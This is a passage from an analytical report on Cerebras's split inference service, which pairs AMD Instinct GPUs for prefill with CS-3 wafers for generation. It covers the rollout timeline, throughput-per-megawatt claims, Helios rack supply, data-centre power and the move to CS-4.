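| 23 July | The service will reach Cerebras Cloud in the second half of the year | Plan |
| 29 July | Helios racks will be in Cerebras's data centres before the end of the year | Plan |
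| 4 August | AMD expects the service to start in the fourth quarter and extend into 2027 | Plan |
| 12 August | Cerebras is running GPUs with its wafers in a laboratory and expects production in the fourth quarter | Laboratory system |
| 12 November | AMD's GPUs and CS-3s together have greatly raised output per megawatt | Result without a figure |
| 14 November | Cerebras measures the split system on GPT-OSS-120B | Customers' requests |
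| 17 November | Cerebras announces that the split system is in production | Limited deployment |

The August laboratory system probably didn't contain a finished Helios rack. Eight days before Cerebras's call, AMD told analysts it would start shipping Helios later that quarter, according to Dolphin Research's transcript. Cerebras's engineers were therefore probably using older Instinct GPUs or early samples. Those would have been enough to develop the routing and the cache transfer, which don't require AMD's newest chips.

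The third-quarter results on 12 November added little about the partnership. NetEase's report of the call includes the remark about output per megawatt. That remark came two days before the measurement that Cerebras later published, so it must rest on earlier tests. Two short reports on the results, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) and 证券时报's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), cover the new cloud deals and the next wafer systems but don't mention AMD.

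Cerebras met its August target about six weeks early. It also met the July target of a service in the second half of the year, if a service with unspecified Instinct GPUs counts. Talpade, who announced the launch for Cerebras, calls the prefill machines "AMD Instinct GPUs" without giving their generation.

### What Cerebras switched on

GPT-OSS-120B was an easy model to start with. It fits in the memory of a single recent Instinct GPU and on two wafers. Two CS-3s draw about 50 kilowatts, whereas the 13 or more that Kimi K2.6 needs would draw at least 300. Cerebras could try the split on a few machines and quickly switch back if something went wrong.

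Cerebras enabled the split on a shared endpoint, an address where many customers send requests for the same model. Talpade's chart compares throughput per megawatt before and after the change, from 14:15 to 18:30 on Saturday 14 November. Token generation did not slow down, so customers may not have noticed the change. Any difference would most likely have been in the time to first token, which depends on the GPUs' prefill speed and the cache transfer, but Talpade doesn't report that time.

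Throughput per megawatt can rise fivefold without customers sending five times as many requests. Cerebras may have served roughly the same traffic with far fewer machines. If the endpoint had been using one megawatt, for example, the split system could have handled its traffic with 200 kilowatts, leaving 800 kilowatts for other models. Cerebras may also have had a queue of requests that it could now accept, or have sent more of its traffic to the machines it was measuring. The chart doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

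The comparison is between earlier and later hours of one afternoon, so a change in traffic could also have affected the result. For example, a few customers with unusually long prompts would make GPU prefill look more valuable. A stronger test would send matching traffic to both systems at the same time over several working days.

### Who can use it?

Cerebras has shown a limited deployment of the joint service, which serves real customers but covers only some models or some users. This goes further than a laboratory demonstration, where the machines work together under the engineers' control, because customers' requests are harder to predict. With general availability, any customer could order the service for a published range of models and expect enough capacity. The abstract for Cerebras's QCon San Francisco talk also describes a "production" platform of GPUs and wafers, but doesn't list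 any models.

Access to GPT-OSS-120B may be wide, since the endpoint is shared. The deployment is limited mainly in its range of models. A customer who wants Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5.6 Sol can't assume that AMD's GPUs will process the prompt, even if Cerebras offers the model. This matters less than it might seem for most customers, because they pay for the model's speed, which the wafers provide with or without GPUs.

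In July, eWeek noted that the companies had not disclosed prices, supported models or production results. Talpade has since supplied a result and named one model, but has not given a price for the split service. Cerebras may not need a separate price if it treats the GPUs as a cheaper way to run endpoints it already sells. Customers would then benefit only if Cerebras passed on some of the saving or had fewer requests queued.

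The four early-access partners have the technology for their own deployments, but that doesn't mean they have opened a service to their customers. Amazon Web Services, one of the four, isn't due to launch its service with Cerebras until early 2027. Partners can choose their own prefill chips, so their deployments may not use AMD's GPUs. Cerebras gives them a reference design that puts both kinds of machine in the same data centre on a single network. It says it is now offering access to more partners.

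### Waiting for Helios

AMD said on 4 August that Helios was in production, with first shipments due late in the third quarter and much larger ones in the fourth. It expected shipments to keep increasing throughout 2027. These forecasts don't show that Cerebras had received a rack by December. By then, less than four weeks remained before the end of 2026, the deadline Cerebras gave SiliconANGLE in July.

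Cerebras needs few racks to keep that promise. If the GPUs draw a quarter as much power as the wafers, as in the earlier example, one Helios rack serves about 40 CS-3s. A single rack would be enough for a first installation and could do the prefill for three 13-wafer copies of Kimi.

Larger orders could be harder to fill. AMD told analysts that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were its three anchor customers for Helios, and that the range of buyers would widen between the fourth quarter and early 2027. This suggests the first racks would go mostly to a few very large customers. But Anthropic's first gigawatt doesn't start until the first half of 2027, so smaller buyers may find it easier to get racks before then.

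AMD also expected manufacturing yields, the share of chips or systems that come out usable, to improve over the first few quarters, which it called normal for such a complex product. Low early yields would limit the number of racks available when Cerebras wanted its first ones.

Wheatley quotes Feldman as saying in November that "long lead times in GPUs and more expense creates opportunity for us", particularly in selling hardware. That is true when a customer is choosing between GPUs and CS systems, but the same delays are a problem for the joint service, because Cerebras has to buy GPUs too.

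The service could still grow if AMD's Helios racks are late. Cerebras already uses some Instinct GPUs, and the pairing with Nvidia's GB300 racks is due in its cloud by the end of December. If AMD can't deliver enough racks, Cerebras can use Nvidia's for some sites or keep running prefill on wafers. A delay would probably hurt AMD's sales more than Cerebras's customers.

### Finding the power

Cerebras had about 700 megawatts of data-centre capacity running or under contract by November, up from just over 600 in August. The November figure includes sites that won't open until late 2027. In August, Cerebras also mentioned a "pipeline" of several gigawatts, which consists of opportunities it is considering but has not secured.

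Cerebras's revenue offers a way to estimate how much capacity was already running. OpenAI's contract is worth about $27 million per megawatt, or between $1.3 million and $2.2 million a quarter if spread over three to five years. 24/7 Wall St. puts Cerebras's third-quarter revenue from cloud and other services at $142 million, which at those rates corresponds to about 65 to 105 megawatts. Other customers may pay more or less than OpenAI, so the estimate is rough, but most of the 700 megawatts was probably still to come.

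Cerebras expected core revenue of $310 million to $330 million in the fourth quarter, at least a third more than in the previous quarter. Some of the increase may come from selling machines, but it would be hard to achieve without opening more cloud capacity. The company spent $549 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier, and arranged to borrow up to $850 million to acquire data centres faster.

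The plan for the split service depends heavily on these new sites. Talpade writes that Cerebras intends to deploy it across "hundreds of megawatts" by the end of 2027, counting its own cloud and its partners' data centres. That means at least 200 megawatts. If a fifth of that power went to GPUs, all in Helios racks, that fifth would run about 160 of them. The rest would run about 6,400 CS-3s or 1,200 CS-4 racks. The real numbers would be somewhat lower, because these estimates leave out cooling and networking.

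Cerebras therefore also has to build its own machines much faster. It said in August that it would raise manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026, with new production lines at three contract manufacturers, Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS. It had also secured the wafers it needed from TSMC. The additional machines will also need buildings with enough electricity to run them.

Talpade uses forecasts from Goldman Sachs to argue that electricity will remain scarce. They show demand for AI inference growing 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, while data-centre capacity grows only 2.2-fold. To serve all of that demand, operators would have to get about 11 times as much inference from each megawatt:

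24 ÷ 2.2 = 10.9

Most operators can't get a fivefold gain from splitting requests, because the gain is relative to wafers working alone and most of the world's inference runs on GPUs. If every operator could, it would cover a good part of the shortage. The forecasts are better evidence that Cerebras will find buyers for extra tokens than that splitting requests can solve the shortage.

### The move to the CS-4

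The joint service runs on the CS-3. When Cerebras reported its results in November, it was still preparing the successor, the CS-4, for volume production. 24/7 Wall St. describes the CS-4 as approaching full production, and 证券时报 describes it as about to enter mass production. Both were reporting the same results, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. 证券时报 adds that another CS system has entered testing. It doesn't give the model number, but the system is probably the CS-5.

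The CS-4 has a new network module and a more modular rack, which Xie and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, expect to be quicker to build and install. That would help Cerebras fill new data centres sooner, if the sites are ready.

Each CS-4 wafer should generate tokens about twice as fast as a CS-3, so it will need about twice as much prefill. A Helios rack that could serve 40 CS-3s would serve only about 20 of the new wafers. But the new wafers also draw nearly twice the power. In this example, the GPUs' power rises only from 25% to about 29% of the wafers' power:

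246 kW ÷ (20 wafers × 43 kW) = 0.29

Cerebras can therefore plan the power supply for a new site before it knows which generation of wafer the site will use. The number of Helios racks it needs depends mainly on the size of the site and the customers' prompts.

Faster wafers make the cache transfer more noticeable. Cerebras says the CS-5, due in early summer 2027, will generate up to 10,000 tokens per second for each user. At that speed, generating a typical coding agent's answer of 214 tokens would take about 0.02 seconds. Sending the 7 GB cache for a 100,000-token Kimi prompt over one 400-gigabit link takes 0.14 seconds, more than six times as long. The user would wait longer for the transfer than for the answer unless Cerebras sends most of the cache during prefill or uses much faster links.
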